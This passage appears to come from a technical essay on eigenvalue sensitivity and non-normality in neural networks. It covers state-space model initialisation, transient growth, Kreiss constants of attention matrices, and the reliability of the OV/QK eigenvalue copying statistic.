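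Engineers exploited this freedom with the HiPPO matrix of state-space models. Its diagonal entries are −1, −2, …, −n, and below the diagonal, the entry in row j and column k is −√((2j − 1)(2k − 1)). A diagonal matrix would make the model faster, but HiPPO's exponentially large κ(V) rules out diagonalizing it directly.

S4, the model that popularized this approach, avoids the problem by splitting HiPPO into a normal matrix and a rank-one matrix. Its successors S4D and S5 discard the rank-one part at initialization, which changes the eigenvalues completely. The normal part is the sum of −1/2 times the identity and a real antisymmetric matrix, so all its eigenvalues have real part −1/2. These eigenvalues suggest oscillations that all fade at the same rate, whereas HiPPO's suggest n memories that each fade at a different rate without oscillating.

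Yet Yu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed, sufficiently smooth input, the outputs of the two systems converge to each other at a rate of 1/n as the state size n grows, provided their input and output weights match. The convergence is not uniform over all inputs, because for every n there are frequencies at which the two systems differ substantially. This difference can matter in practice. Yu and colleagues trained S4D to estimate the amplitude of sine waves with frequencies up to 80. At higher frequencies, where the true amplitudes were between 0 and 1, it produced estimates below −4.

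Their own remedy, perturb-then-diagonalize, adds a small matrix E to HiPPO and diagonalizes the sum, which keeps the rank-one part. They search for an E that keeps both κ(V) and ‖E‖ small, rather than drawing it at random. With the input and output vectors scaled to length 1 and ‖E‖ small, the response at every frequency changes by at most about (2 ln n + 4)‖E‖, or about 12‖E‖ for n = 64. This bound holds however far the eigenvalues have moved.

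The table gives test accuracies on Long-Range Arena, averaged over its six tasks, and on Path-X, one of those tasks.

| Model | Matrix at the start of training | Average | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | HiPPO, split into two parts | 86.1% | 96.4% |
| S4D | Normal part only | 84.9% | 92.0% |
| S4-PTD | Perturbed HiPPO | 86.6% | 96.4% |
| S5 | Normal part only | 87.5% | 98.6% |
| S5-PTD | Perturbed HiPPO | 87.6% | 98.5% |

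Perturbing HiPPO instead of discarding part of it improved S4D by 1.7 points but barely improved S5. On a separate image task, accuracy was best when ‖E‖ was between 1% and 100% of HiPPO's norm. Accuracy fell with larger perturbations, and also with smaller ones, which left the eigenvectors too badly conditioned. In the same experiment, κ(V) was roughly proportional to 1/‖E‖, consistent with the theorem of Banks and colleagues.

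Later state-space models mostly avoid the difficulty by keeping their matrices diagonal throughout training. S5 does this, as does Mamba, a state-space language model from 2023. Mamba-2 goes further and uses a multiple of the identity at each step. A diagonal matrix is normal and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, so changing an entry by 0.001 moves the corresponding eigenvalue by exactly 0.001.

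The eigenvalues in these models are therefore well determined as parameters, but they do not necessarily correspond to separate memories. If two modes have large coefficients that nearly cancel in the output, neither decay rate necessarily describes how long the network retains information. HiPPO and its perturbed version have different eigenvalues but give almost the same output for every input, so their shared behavior cannot be evidence for either set of timescales. A claim about how long such a model retains information requires measuring the output, such as how quickly the response to a single input dies away.

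### How gradient noise differs

All the results above about random noise assume that the entries are independent, but the entries of a gradient update are not. For a weight matrix that acts on one vector per token, the gradient is a sum of rank-one terms a₁b₁∗ + a₂b₂∗ + …, with one term for each token in the batch. The vector bᵢ is the matrix's input for token i, and aᵢ is the error signal that backpropagation returns to its output. With 500 tokens, the gradient has rank at most 500, however wide the matrix is. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each entry separately, which usually raises the rank but does not make the entries independent.

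A small multiple of such an update shifts an eigenvalue in proportion to

((y∗a₁)(b₁∗x) + (y∗a₂)(b₂∗x) + …) / y∗x.

The shift is large if the error signals line up with the left eigenvector and the inputs line up with the right one. Both can happen in a recurrent network, because the forward pass repeatedly multiplies the state by W, which turns it toward the right eigenvector of the slowest mode, and backpropagation repeatedly multiplies the error signal by the transpose of W, which turns it toward the left eigenvector of the same mode. The gradient then comes close to a multiple of yx∗, the worst-case perturbation for that eigenvalue.

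This weakens the objection that perturbations from training are not worst-case. If the loss depends on an eigenvalue, gradient descent moves the weights in exactly the direction that changes that eigenvalue fastest. Near the end of training, however, the same dependence can protect the eigenvalue, because a random change to it raises the loss and later updates tend to reverse the change. Eigenvalues that the task does not depend on lack this protection.

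Ahmadian and colleagues study a model between these extremes, in which the noise has the form LJR. J has independent entries of variance 1/n, and the fixed matrices L and R introduce correlations between rows and between columns. The typical first-order shift under this noise is

‖L∗y‖‖Rx‖ / (√n |y∗x|).

Suppose the noise has operator norm 2σ but acts only within a 16-dimensional space that contains both eigenvectors. The typical shift is then κ(λ)σ/4, one eighth of the worst case, whether the matrix has 100 rows or 4096. If the eigenvectors are perpendicular to that space, the first-order shift is zero. Correlated noise can therefore shift an eigenvalue much more than independent noise of the same norm, or much less. LJR only approximates gradient noise, because it treats the correlations between rows and between columns separately, while each error signal in a gradient belongs to a particular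 input.

The regularization theorems do not apply to low-rank noise either. If a matrix contains a Jordan block in coordinates that the noise does not affect, it remains defective however large the noise is elsewhere. Random initialization is a better reason to expect moderate condition numbers, since most networks start with independent random weights in every entry. The theorems would apply directly if training then added a fixed matrix, but the updates depend on the initial weights, so the proofs do not cover this case.

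For a particular network, two saved copies of the weights from different points in training can settle the matter. Let E be the difference between them, and compute

|y∗Ex| / (‖x‖‖y‖)

for the eigenvalue of interest. Independent noise would give about ‖E‖_F/n, and the worst-case perturbation would give ‖E‖. A result near ‖E‖_F/n justifies using the typical shift. If the result is close to ‖E‖, the change is aligned with the eigenvectors, and κ(λ)‖E‖ is the realistic estimate of how far the eigenvalue moves.

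## Well-determined eigenvalues that misdescribe behaviour: transient growth

An eigenvalue can barely change under any realistic change to the weights and still poorly describe what the matrix does to its inputs. Let A be the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8). Its eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.8, both have condition numbers of about 10. An error of 0.001 in the lower-left corner moves them to 0.909 and 0.791, a shift of about 0.01. An eigenvalue of 0.9 implies a memory of 9.5 steps and 0.909 implies 10.5, so the error hardly matters. From the eigenvalues alone, we would expect every input to fade from the first step.

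The input (0, 1) grows instead. After k steps, its first coordinate is the upper-right entry of Aᵏ, which equals 10(0.9ᵏ − 0.8ᵏ).

| Steps k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-right entry of Aᵏ | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.47 | 2.69 | 2.41 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.9ᵏ | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

This temporary increase is transient growth. It comes from cancellation between the eigenvectors, which are (1, 0) for 0.9 and (−10, 1) for 0.8. The input is the sum of two much longer vectors:

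(0, 1) = 10·(1, 0) + (−10, 1).

At the start, the 10 and the −10 cancel exactly. Both terms shrink at every step, but the second shrinks faster, so it cancels less and less of the first.

After many steps, only the mode with the largest eigenvalue matters, and the norm of Aᵏ is close to κ(λ)|λ|ᵏ. The condition number is therefore also the factor by which the eigenvalue alone underestimates the long-run response to the worst input. A κ(λ) of 10 is harmless when it multiplies an error of 0.001, but here it also multiplies the signal. By step 20 the entry in the table falls by about 9% a step, close to the 10% expected from the eigenvalue, but a network that applies A only six times stops well before then.

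### The Kreiss constant

Pseudospectra can detect transient growth without computing any powers. For a matrix with spectral radius below 1, the Kreiss constant K(A) is the largest value of

(|z| − 1) ‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖

over all complex z outside the unit circle (strictly, the least upper bound). Equivalently, take the farthest distance that the ε-pseudospectrum extends beyond the unit circle, divide it by ε, and choose the ε that makes the ratio largest. The Kreiss matrix theorem states that

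K(A) ≤ maxₖ ‖Aᵏ‖ ≤ e·n·K(A),

where n is the size of the matrix and e ≈ 2.718.

For the matrix in the table, K(A) is about 1.87. A perturbation of norm about 0.091 is enough to make 1.17 an eigenvalue, and 0.17/0.091 is about 1.87. If A were normal with the same eigenvalues, a perturbation of that size could not move any of them as far as 1. By the theorem, some power of A has norm at least 1.87 and no power has norm above 10.1. The largest norm is 2.76, at step 6.

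The lower bound follows from a series expansion. If every power of A has norm at most C, then (zI − A)⁻¹ = I/z + A/z² + A²/z³ + … has norm at most C/(|z| − 1) when |z| > 1, so K(A) is at most C.

*From the Buffon Needle Problem to the Kreiss Matrix Theorem* (Wegert and Trefethen, 1994) gives the proof of the upper bound. For unit vectors u and v, let q(z) = v∗(zI − A)⁻¹u, which is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most n. Cauchy's integral formula expresses v∗Aᵏu as 1/(2πi) times the integral of zᵏq(z) around a circle that encloses the eigenvalues. Integration by parts replaces zᵏq(z) by −zᵏ⁺¹q′(z)/(k + 1). On the circle of radius 1 + 1/(k + 1), |zᵏ⁺¹| is at most e and |q| is at most (k + 1)K(A). The integral of |q′| is the length of the curve that q traces, and Marc Spijker proved in 1991 that this length is at most 2πn times the largest |q|. Combining these bounds shows that |v∗Aᵏu| is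 at most e·n·K(A).

Wegert and Trefethen list nine versions of the upper bound, from Heinz-Otto Kreiss's in 1962 to Spijker's, whose constant, e·n, is the best possible. For a matrix of width 4096, that constant is about 11,000, which is too large for the bound to be of much use. The lower bound is more useful at that size because it proves that growth occurs. If K(A) is exactly 1, however, no power of A has norm above 2, whatever the size of the matrix.

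A similar bound holds for continuous-time networks, based on how far the pseudospectrum extends to the right of the imaginary axis instead of outside the unit circle. *DAGGER* (2026) compares networks built by four methods, with the largest real part of the eigenvalues held equal. At ε = 0.1, their pseudospectra extend 0.18, 0.27, 0.46 and 0.83 to the right of the axis. Dividing these distances by ε shows that the networks must amplify some input by at least 1.8, 2.7, 4.6 and 8.3 times.

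### Which non-normal matrices amplify

If a network applies A in discrete steps, some input grows at the first step exactly when ‖A‖ > 1. If ‖A‖ ≤ 1, no input ever grows, because no step can lengthen it.

For continuous time, Bondanelli and Ostojic (2020), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, describe a test based on the symmetric part of the connection matrix. Their network follows dr/dt = −r + Jr, where r holds the activities of the units. It is stable when every eigenvalue of J has real part below 1. Write J_S for the symmetric part (J + Jᵀ)/2. The relative rate at which the length of r changes is

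rᵀ(J_S − I)r / ‖r‖².

The antisymmetric part of J does not affect the rate because it moves r only at right angles to itself. The maximum rate is the top eigenvalue of J_S minus 1, so some input grows exactly when that eigenvalue is above 1.

If J is the matrix from the table, the top eigenvalue of J_S is 1.35, so some input initially grows at a rate of 35% per unit of time. If the upper-right entry is 0.2 instead of 1, the matrix is still non-normal, but the top eigenvalue of J_S is only 0.96 and every input decays from the start. Non-normality is necessary but not sufficient for transient growth in a stable network.

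The same is true of random connections. If J is a large Ginibre matrix multiplied by g, its spectral radius is about g and the top eigenvalue of J_S is about √2·g. The network is non-normal for every positive g, but it amplifies only when g is between about 0.71 and 1. In discrete time, growth is possible once g exceeds 0.5, because the norm of J is about 2g.

‖Aᵏ‖ measures the gain only for the most amplified input, just as κ(λ) measures sensitivity only to the worst perturbation. The root-mean-square gain for a random input is ‖Aᵏ‖_F/√n. If a 1000-by-1000 matrix triples one direction and halves all the perpendicular ones, this gain is 0.51, barely more than the 0.5 it would be if the matrix halved every direction. A claim about amplification therefore needs to specify which inputs the network receives.

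### Amplification and memory without slow eigenvalues

Neuroscientists used transient growth to explain behavior that eigenvalues near 1 explain poorly. A pattern of activity that excites itself, with eigenvalue λ, amplifies a constant input by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), but it also takes longer to decay by the same factor.

Murphy and Miller (2009), in *Balanced amplification*, proposed a mechanism that avoids this delay. They wanted to explain why spontaneous activity in the visual cortex of cats resembles the activity that oriented stimuli evoke. In a simple case of this mechanism, with one excitatory and one inhibitory population, both rows of the connection matrix could be (5, −5.5). This matrix sends (1, −1), a small excess of excitation over inhibition, to (10.5, 10.5), even though its eigenvalues, 0 and −0.5, suggest no amplification. The imbalance raises the activity of both populations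 together, and the inhibition then lowers it again.

Under the continuous dynamics above, an imbalance of length 1 produces a joint response that peaks at 3.1 after 0.8 units of time. The two components of this response decay at rates 1 and 1.5, at least as fast as a unit with no connections. In the Schur form, the amplification comes from the entry of size 10.5 in N.

N can also store information. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (Goldman, 2009) showed that a network can retain an input by passing it along a chain of activity patterns, none of which sustains itself. This works even when the units themselves don't form a visible chain. If we rotate a 100-by-100 Jordan block to random perpendicular axes, every unit connects to every other, but the network still moves an input through 100 patterns in turn. It retains the input at full strength for 99 steps and then loses it completely.

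All the exact eigenvalues of this network are 0, so the formula τ = 1/|ln|λ|| gives no memory. Adding noise of about one millionth to each weight moves most of the eigenvalues to an absolute value near 0.88, which would still suggest a memory of only about eight steps. The absence of a stable eigenvalue near 1 is therefore not evidence that a recurrent network forgets quickly.

Saturating activation functions can make the response last even longer. In the 200-unit networks of Christodoulou and colleagues, every eigenvalue had real part below 0.5, so no mode of the linear network took longer than 400 milliseconds to decay to about a third of its size. In the most amplifying network, linear activity grew to about 100,000 times its initial level, which no real circuit could do. With a saturating activation function, the growth stayed bounded but the activity lasted more than ten seconds.

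### Do trained networks use the non-normal part?

*Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* tests this with an architecture that stores its recurrent matrix in Schur form. A penalty keeps the absolute values of the eigenvalues close to 1, but training can adjust their angles freely. It can also adjust the entries of N, with only a mild penalty on the size of N. If N were useless, training could reduce it to zero and leave a nearly orthogonal matrix.

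N ended up almost zero on a copying task, in which the network had to read ten symbols, wait about 200 steps and reproduce them. In a network trained to predict the next character of English text, N kept substantial structure, including a component that passes information along a chain like Goldman's. This network's eigenvalues had an average absolute value of 0.958, which corresponds to a memory of about 23 characters. A researcher who looked only at the eigenvalues would conclude only that this network forgot faster than the copying network, and would miss the chain.

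The gain in accuracy was small. With 1,024 hidden units and gradients computed over 150 steps, the network needed 1.47 bits per character, compared with 1.51 for the best orthogonal network, or 1.49 when the two had equal numbers of parameters. An LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates, reached 1.37. The difference between the tasks is stronger evidence than these scores, because training the same architecture preserved N on one task and removed it on the other.

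A more direct test would be to delete parts of N from the trained network, as *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* does for other recurrent networks. If deleting a block that makes up a noticeable share of N barely changes the output, the block is probably irrelevant to the task. A sharp drop in performance shows that the network depends on the block.

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) examines networks that solve problems by applying one learned step many times. In the successful ones, the operator norm was 4 to 5.4 times the spectral radius, whereas the ratio for a large Ginibre matrix is about 2. Random test directions did not grow, so only a narrow set of inputs was amplified. But a Neural GPU had a ratio of 17.7, and its state drifted to zero. A high ratio therefore does not show that a network uses its transient growth to compute anything useful.

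Transient growth can also affect training, because Adam and momentum updates are generally non-normal. Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, found that κ(V) for the momentum update of a 241-parameter network was mostly 50 to 500 during a period of loss spikes and 10 to 30 afterward, while the spectral radius stayed between 1.00 and 1.04. However, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, a standard warning sign, crossed its threshold before κ(V) rose.

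### Attention matrices and their diagonals

In a causal language model, a head's attention matrix has one row per token, containing the weights that token gives to itself and to earlier tokens. Each row sums to 1. The causal mask makes the matrix lower triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, the weights that tokens give to themselves. The eigenvalues don't depend on how each token's remaining weight is divided among earlier tokens.

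For a text of three tokens, a head in which every token attends to the first has an attention matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). A head in which each token attends to the one before it has rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), since the first token can only attend to itself. Both matrices have eigenvalues 1, 0 and 0, although the first head copies information from the first token to every position and the second copies it from each token to the next.

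*Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) also derives the eigenvalues from the diagonal and analyzes the singular values separately. If every token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens, the i-th eigenvalue is 1/i. The eigenvalues then decrease only because later tokens divide their attention among more tokens.

Li used 128-token texts and the attention matrices of GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B to test whether pseudospectra and Kreiss constants reveal more than these eigenvalues. The Kreiss constant K(A) of the attention matrix A itself does not help. The powers of almost any such matrix approach the matrix P whose rows are all (1, 0, …, 0), which replaces every token's content with the first token's. P has norm √n because it copies one number to n positions. Near z = 1 the resolvent of A is approximately P/(z − 1), so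 K(A) is at least √n.

Li measured K(A) as 11.314, or √128, for every trained and randomized matrix. In general, K(A) equals √n. The entries in each row of Aᵏ are nonnegative and sum to 1, so each row has length at most 1 and the norm of Aᵏ is at most √n. By the Kreiss theorem, K(A) is also at most √n. The mask therefore determines K(A) before training.

To remove the effect of the mask, Li subtracted P. Since AP = PA = P² = P, the powers separate exactly:

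Aᵏ = P + (A − P)ᵏ.

The matrix A − P describes how long anything other than the first token's content survives. Li compared its Kreiss constant with that of a matched null, made by shuffling each row's attention weights among the positions on or below the diagonal. The shuffle preserves how concentrated each token's attention is but randomizes which tokens receive it.

| | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
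|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 384 | 1,024 |
| Significantly above the shuffled matrices | 12 | 38 | 2 |
| Significantly below them | 125 | 330 | 1,021 |
| Median ratio of trained to shuffled Kreiss constant | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Most trained heads thus show less transient growth than chance would give. Many are attention sinks, which place most of their attention on the first token. For such a head, A is close to P, so almost nothing remains after the subtraction. In all three models, heads that attend to the previous token tended to have higher values relative to their nulls, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.60. But GPT-2's best-known previous-token head had a constant of 9.6, against 9.1 for its shuffled version, so the large value mostly reflects how concentrated the head's attention is.

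In two GPT-2 heads, the norm of (A − P)ᵏ kept rising, to 15.6 after 19 applications and 15.9 after 64. No shuffled matrix did this. Li calls these heads amplifiers, and found that they take the difference between the first two tokens and write it almost equally to all later positions. Both norms are close to √254 ≈ 15.94, the upper bound for any attention matrix of this size, since each of the 127 nonzero rows of (A − P)ᵏ has length at most √2. The growth therefore comes from copying one difference to more positions, without making it larger at any of them. GPT-2 also never applies a head's matrix 19 times in succession, since it has 12 layers with different heads.

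The Kreiss constant also depends on the input. Induction heads continue repeated sequences by looking up what followed the current token earlier in the text. On ordinary text, GPT-2's induction heads behave as sinks, with constants of 1.0 to 1.6 after P is subtracted. When Li gave the model a random sequence twice in a row, the constants rose to between 2.0 and 2.8, a change that no single number computed from the weights alone could show.

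Li also tested what causes the low constants in Llama-3-8B by holding three coordinates of the residual stream fixed. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, and the typical Kreiss constant rose from 1.4 to 7.4. Fixing three random coordinates instead had almost no effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the targeted intervention left the sinks intact. The results support a link between sinks and low transient growth, but the intervention was far from precise because it more than doubled the prediction loss in all three models.

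### Eigenvalues across many layers

Li next averaged the attention matrices of all heads in each layer, subtracted P and multiplied the results across layers. The norm of the product measures how much content other than the first token's could remain if the model consisted only of averaged attention. The eigenvalue prediction for this norm is the product of the layers' spectral radii. The last two rows below spread each ratio evenly over the layers.

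| | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 32 |
| Measured survival | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.7 × 10⁻²² |
| Eigenvalue prediction | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻³³ |
| Measured ÷ predicted, trained | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Measured ÷ predicted, shuffled | 4.8 | 0.00075 | 0.00000006 |
| Ratio per layer, trained | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Ratio per layer, shuffled | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

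The eigenvalues underestimate survival in the trained models by factors of about ten million to a hundred billion. As Li's abstract says, the matched nulls, in which attention is shuffled, don't show this underestimate. However, only GPT-2's null has a small error. In the nulls of the deeper models, the eigenvalues overestimate survival by a factor of about 1,300 in Pythia and 17 million in Llama.

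The product of the layers' spectral radii can underestimate the norm of the product of their matrices only if at least one matrix is non-normal. A normal matrix's spectral radius equals its norm, so if all the matrices are normal, the product of their spectral radii is an upper bound. Overestimates can occur even with diagonal matrices. If one layer multiplies two coordinates by 0.9 and 0.1 and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 0.9, the product of the spectral radii is 0.81, but the norm of the product is 0.09.

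Li's evidence therefore supports the claim that trained attention preserves more than we would expect from its eigenvalues, but it doesn't show that eigenvalues are accurate without training. The comparison also doesn't isolate the non-normal part, because shuffling moves attention weights onto and off the diagonal, which changes the eigenvalues.

The huge ratios in the trained models come from errors of only about a factor of two to four per layer, compounded over depth. In Llama, both the predicted and measured values are far too small to matter in practice. The product also ignores the residual stream. When Li imitated the residual stream by mixing the averaged attention equally with the identity, 0.41 of the deviation survived GPT-2's 12 layers, and the eigenvalue prediction was too low by a factor of only about 300. This version still leaves out the OV matrices and the feedforward layers,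 and averaging the heads hides any route that depends on particular heads.

Li also compared how well two sets of features predicted the behaviour of heads held out from fitting, using rules fixed in advance. One set consisted of Kreiss constants, pseudospectral radii and other measures of non-normality. The other combined eigenvalues with norms, attention statistics and features from Li's companion study of QK matrices. The non-normality features improved predictions of how long a head's transient lasts in all three models, and of which heads attend to the previous token in two of them. In Llama, they explained about 45% of the variation in how long transients last, compared with 31% to 42% for the other set, depending on how Li scaled the features.

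They did not help identify induction heads, for which simpler attention statistics were enough. Neither set predicted which heads the model depends on, as measured by removing each head, and the explained variation was close to zero in every model. A Kreiss constant can help classify what a head does with its tokens, but testing whether the model needs that head still requires an intervention.

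## Eigenvalues of attention weights read as copying or routing

A head's attention matrix changes with the input text, but its OV and QK matrices depend only on the trained weights. Researchers can therefore compute their eigenvalues once and use them to infer whether the head copies tokens or selects them by position.

### The copying statistic

Suppose a head attends to a single token. The embedding matrix W_E turns the token into a vector in the residual stream, and W_OV turns that vector into what the head adds to the stream. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the addition into a change in every token's logit, its score before the softmax function converts all the scores into probabilities. The product

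M = W_U W_OV W_E

combines the three steps. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in token i's logit when the head attends to token j, so the diagonal shows how each token affects its own logit.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues wanted to summarize them in one number. If Mv = λv and λ is positive, then v is a combination of tokens that raises the logits of the same combination. For example, v might have positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular ones. Through this mode, attending to a plural word raises the logits of plural words and lowers those of singular words. The copying statistic measures how far the positive eigenvalues outweigh the rest:

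(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) / (|λ₁| + |λ₂| + … + |λₙ|).

It is 1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are positive, −1 if all are negative, and close to 0 for a random matrix.

In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 had a statistic well above chance, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw in the largest entries of M. They also applied the statistic to the QK side of a two-layer model, where a positive value means that tokens attend to matching tokens. The induction heads had high values on both sides. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads because they interacted strongly with a previous-token head. A strong interaction could equally have had negative eigenvalues, so the positive signs were additional evidence.

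*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that the statistic correlated well with a measure of copying based on what heads output in small attention-only models. Later papers use the statistic to label heads. For example, *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses it to identify heads that copy with a negative sign. In that case, a plot of the OV matrix also shows a strong negative diagonal, so the label does not depend on the eigenvalues.

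The 2025 study *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trained a one-layer model with two heads and a vocabulary of eight tokens. The model receives two names, then one of them again, and has to predict the other. The study calls the first head a copying head because of its OV eigenvalues. In a separate test, the head's output pointed mostly toward the sum of the two names' directions, which supports this label.

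The study also mistakenly describes the statistic as the "fraction of positive eigenvalues". A fraction cannot be negative, but the study reports values of −0.06 and −0.65 for the two QK matrices. The first QK matrix has eigenvalues of about −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i. Dividing their sum, −0.6, by the sum of their absolute values, 10.8, gives −0.06, although two of the three eigenvalues have positive real parts.

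### A perfect statistic without copying

Elhage and colleagues describe a matrix with positive eigenvalues as "copying on average" rather than in every case. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its copying statistic is 3/3 = 1, the highest possible. But its first column is (−1, −3), so attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1.

The eigenvectors are (1, 1) for eigenvalue 1 and (2, 3) for eigenvalue 2. In terms of these, the first token is

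(1, 0) = 3·(1, 1) − (2, 3).

M leaves the first part unchanged and doubles the second, as their eigenvalues suggest. The second part is subtracted, so the result is (3, 3) − (4, 6) = (−1, −3).

Both eigenvalues have a condition number of √26, or about 5.1, so this takes only mild non-normality. For a real two-by-two matrix with positive eigenvalues a < b, the smallest value of xᵀMx over vectors x of length 1 is

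(a + b)/2 − κ(λ)(b − a)/2.

At least one direction therefore lowers its own score if and only if κ(λ) is greater than (a + b)/(b − a), which is 3 in this example. No direction can lower its own score in a normal matrix with positive eigenvalues.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a token's probability can rise even when its logit falls. If these two tokens were the whole vocabulary, attending to the first would lower its logit by 1 and the other's by 3, so the first token's probability would rise. The transpose of M, with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4), has the same eigenvalues and condition numbers, and the copying statistic is 1 for both matrices. With the transpose, however, attending to the first token lowers its logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the first token's probability falls.

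Even when a matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, positive eigenvalues do not guarantee copying. For example, the symmetric matrix with rows (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 4) has two positive eigenvalues, but attending to the first token raises the second token's logit more than the first token's.

The direct test is to check the diagonal entries token by token. *Copy Suppression* (2023) did this for a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of tokens it attends to. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. Both percentages measure how often the head follows this pattern, which can't be determined from a sum of eigenvalues.

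### How noise affects the statistic

The eigenvalues of M sum to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Adding a perturbation E to M changes the trace by exactly the trace of E, whatever the condition numbers are. If the entries of E are independent with variance σ²/n, this change is typically about σ. The numerator of the copying statistic is therefore reliable even when every individual eigenvalue is sensitive to perturbation.

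The denominator has no such protection. Take the earlier matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1.1), and put δ in its lower-left corner.

| δ | Eigenvalues | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Copying statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 2.47 and −0.37 | 2.1 | 2.83 | 0.74 |
| −0.02 | 1.05 ± 1.41i | 2.1 | 3.52 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 11.05 and −8.95 | 2.1 | 20.0 | 0.10 |

The norm of the matrix is about 100, so a change of 1% in the worst direction reduces the statistic from 1 to 0.10.

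The sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values is never smaller than the trace, so a perturbation that leaves the trace unchanged can lower a statistic of 1 but cannot raise it. For a strongly non-normal head, a low value may reflect noise more than the absence of copying.

Dividing the trace by the sum of the singular values would give a more stable statistic, because a perturbation changes that sum by at most the sum of the perturbation's singular values. This ratio equals 1 only for a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. It is 0.51 for the counterexample with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4), and 0.02 for the matrix in the table whether δ is 0 or 1.

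*ReDeEP* (2024), a method for detecting when a language model departs from documents it was given, replaces the eigenvalues with their sum, the trace, to save computation. It treats a positive trace as a sign that more eigenvalues are positive than negative, but the eigenvalues 5, −1, −1 and −1 also have a positive trace. The method refines the estimate with Gershgorin discs, regions around the diagonal entries that together contain all the eigenvalues. It then ranks heads partly by the absolute value of the trace, so on that part of the ranking a head that strongly suppresses the tokens it attends to can score as high as one that strongly copies them. Replacing the eigenvalues is also unnecessary, because each head's small core matrix gives its nonzero eigenvalues exactly.

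Individual OV eigenvalues are more sensitive to noise than their sum. Li and Altafini (2026), in *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method*, studied ALBERT, a family of models that apply the same layer repeatedly, and combined all the heads' value and output weights into one matrix. In ALBERT-base, the two leading eigenvalues are 3.8624 and 3.7738, and their eigenvectors have a correlation of 0.98. If we treat this correlation as the cosine of the angle between the eigenvectors, both eigenvalues have condition numbers of at least 5. A perturbation of norm about 0.0045, roughly 0.1% of the leading eigenvalue, could then merge the two eigenvalues, and a slightly larger one could make them complex.

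That is a worst case, but the model's behavior is another reason to treat the two eigenvalues as a pair. In a simplified ALBERT-base without its feedforward layers, Li and Altafini often found tokens in the plane of the two eigenvectors, rather than along the leading one, after the usual 12 layers. They typically saw alignment with the leading eigenvector only when they extended the model to 60 layers.

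### Why OV and QK eigenvalues differ in kind

W_OV maps residual stream vectors to residual stream vectors, so changing coordinates to x′ = Sx turns W_OV into SW_OVS⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues.

The QK matrix, written M below, turns two vectors into a score, xᵀMy, where x belongs to the attending token and y to the token it might attend to. This function of x and y is a bilinear form. If a change of coordinates replaces every vector v with Sv, the matrix of the form becomes (S⁻¹)ᵀMS⁻¹. The new matrix has the same eigenvalues as M whenever S is orthogonal, but generally different ones otherwise.

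For example, let M have rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1 ± i, which would suggest a rotation. Measuring the second coordinate in units ten times larger turns M into the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (−10, 100). Its eigenvalues are real, about 2.02 and 98.98, although every attention score is unchanged. The same change of units turns an OV matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) into the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (−0.1, 1), which still has eigenvalues 1 ± i.

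QK eigenvalues are therefore meaningful only relative to a choice of lengths and angles. Normalization layers partly fix this choice because they divide each vector by its length, so a non-orthogonal change of coordinates would alter the model. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* multiplies the normalization gains into M, which gives a well-defined spectrum. The 2025 indirect-object study instead described the inputs as tokens and analyzed W_EᵀMW_E, which usually has different eigenvalues for the same head. A claim about a head's QK eigenvalues should therefore specify the matrix.

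The same ambiguity can affect OV eigenvalues, because W_OV and W_U W_OV W_E are different matrices. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examined heads that map words such as "hot" to their opposites. In nearly all of the 13 models studied, the best such head had large negative eigenvalues with almost no imaginary part, which the author interpreted as directions that the head inverts. The matrix that perfectly swaps two words, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), does have an eigenvalue of −1 for the difference between the words and 1 for what they share. But the author's attempts to manipulate the inverting directions were inconclusive, probably, the author suggests, because these heads also convert vectors from the form used for input tokens to the form used for output tokens.

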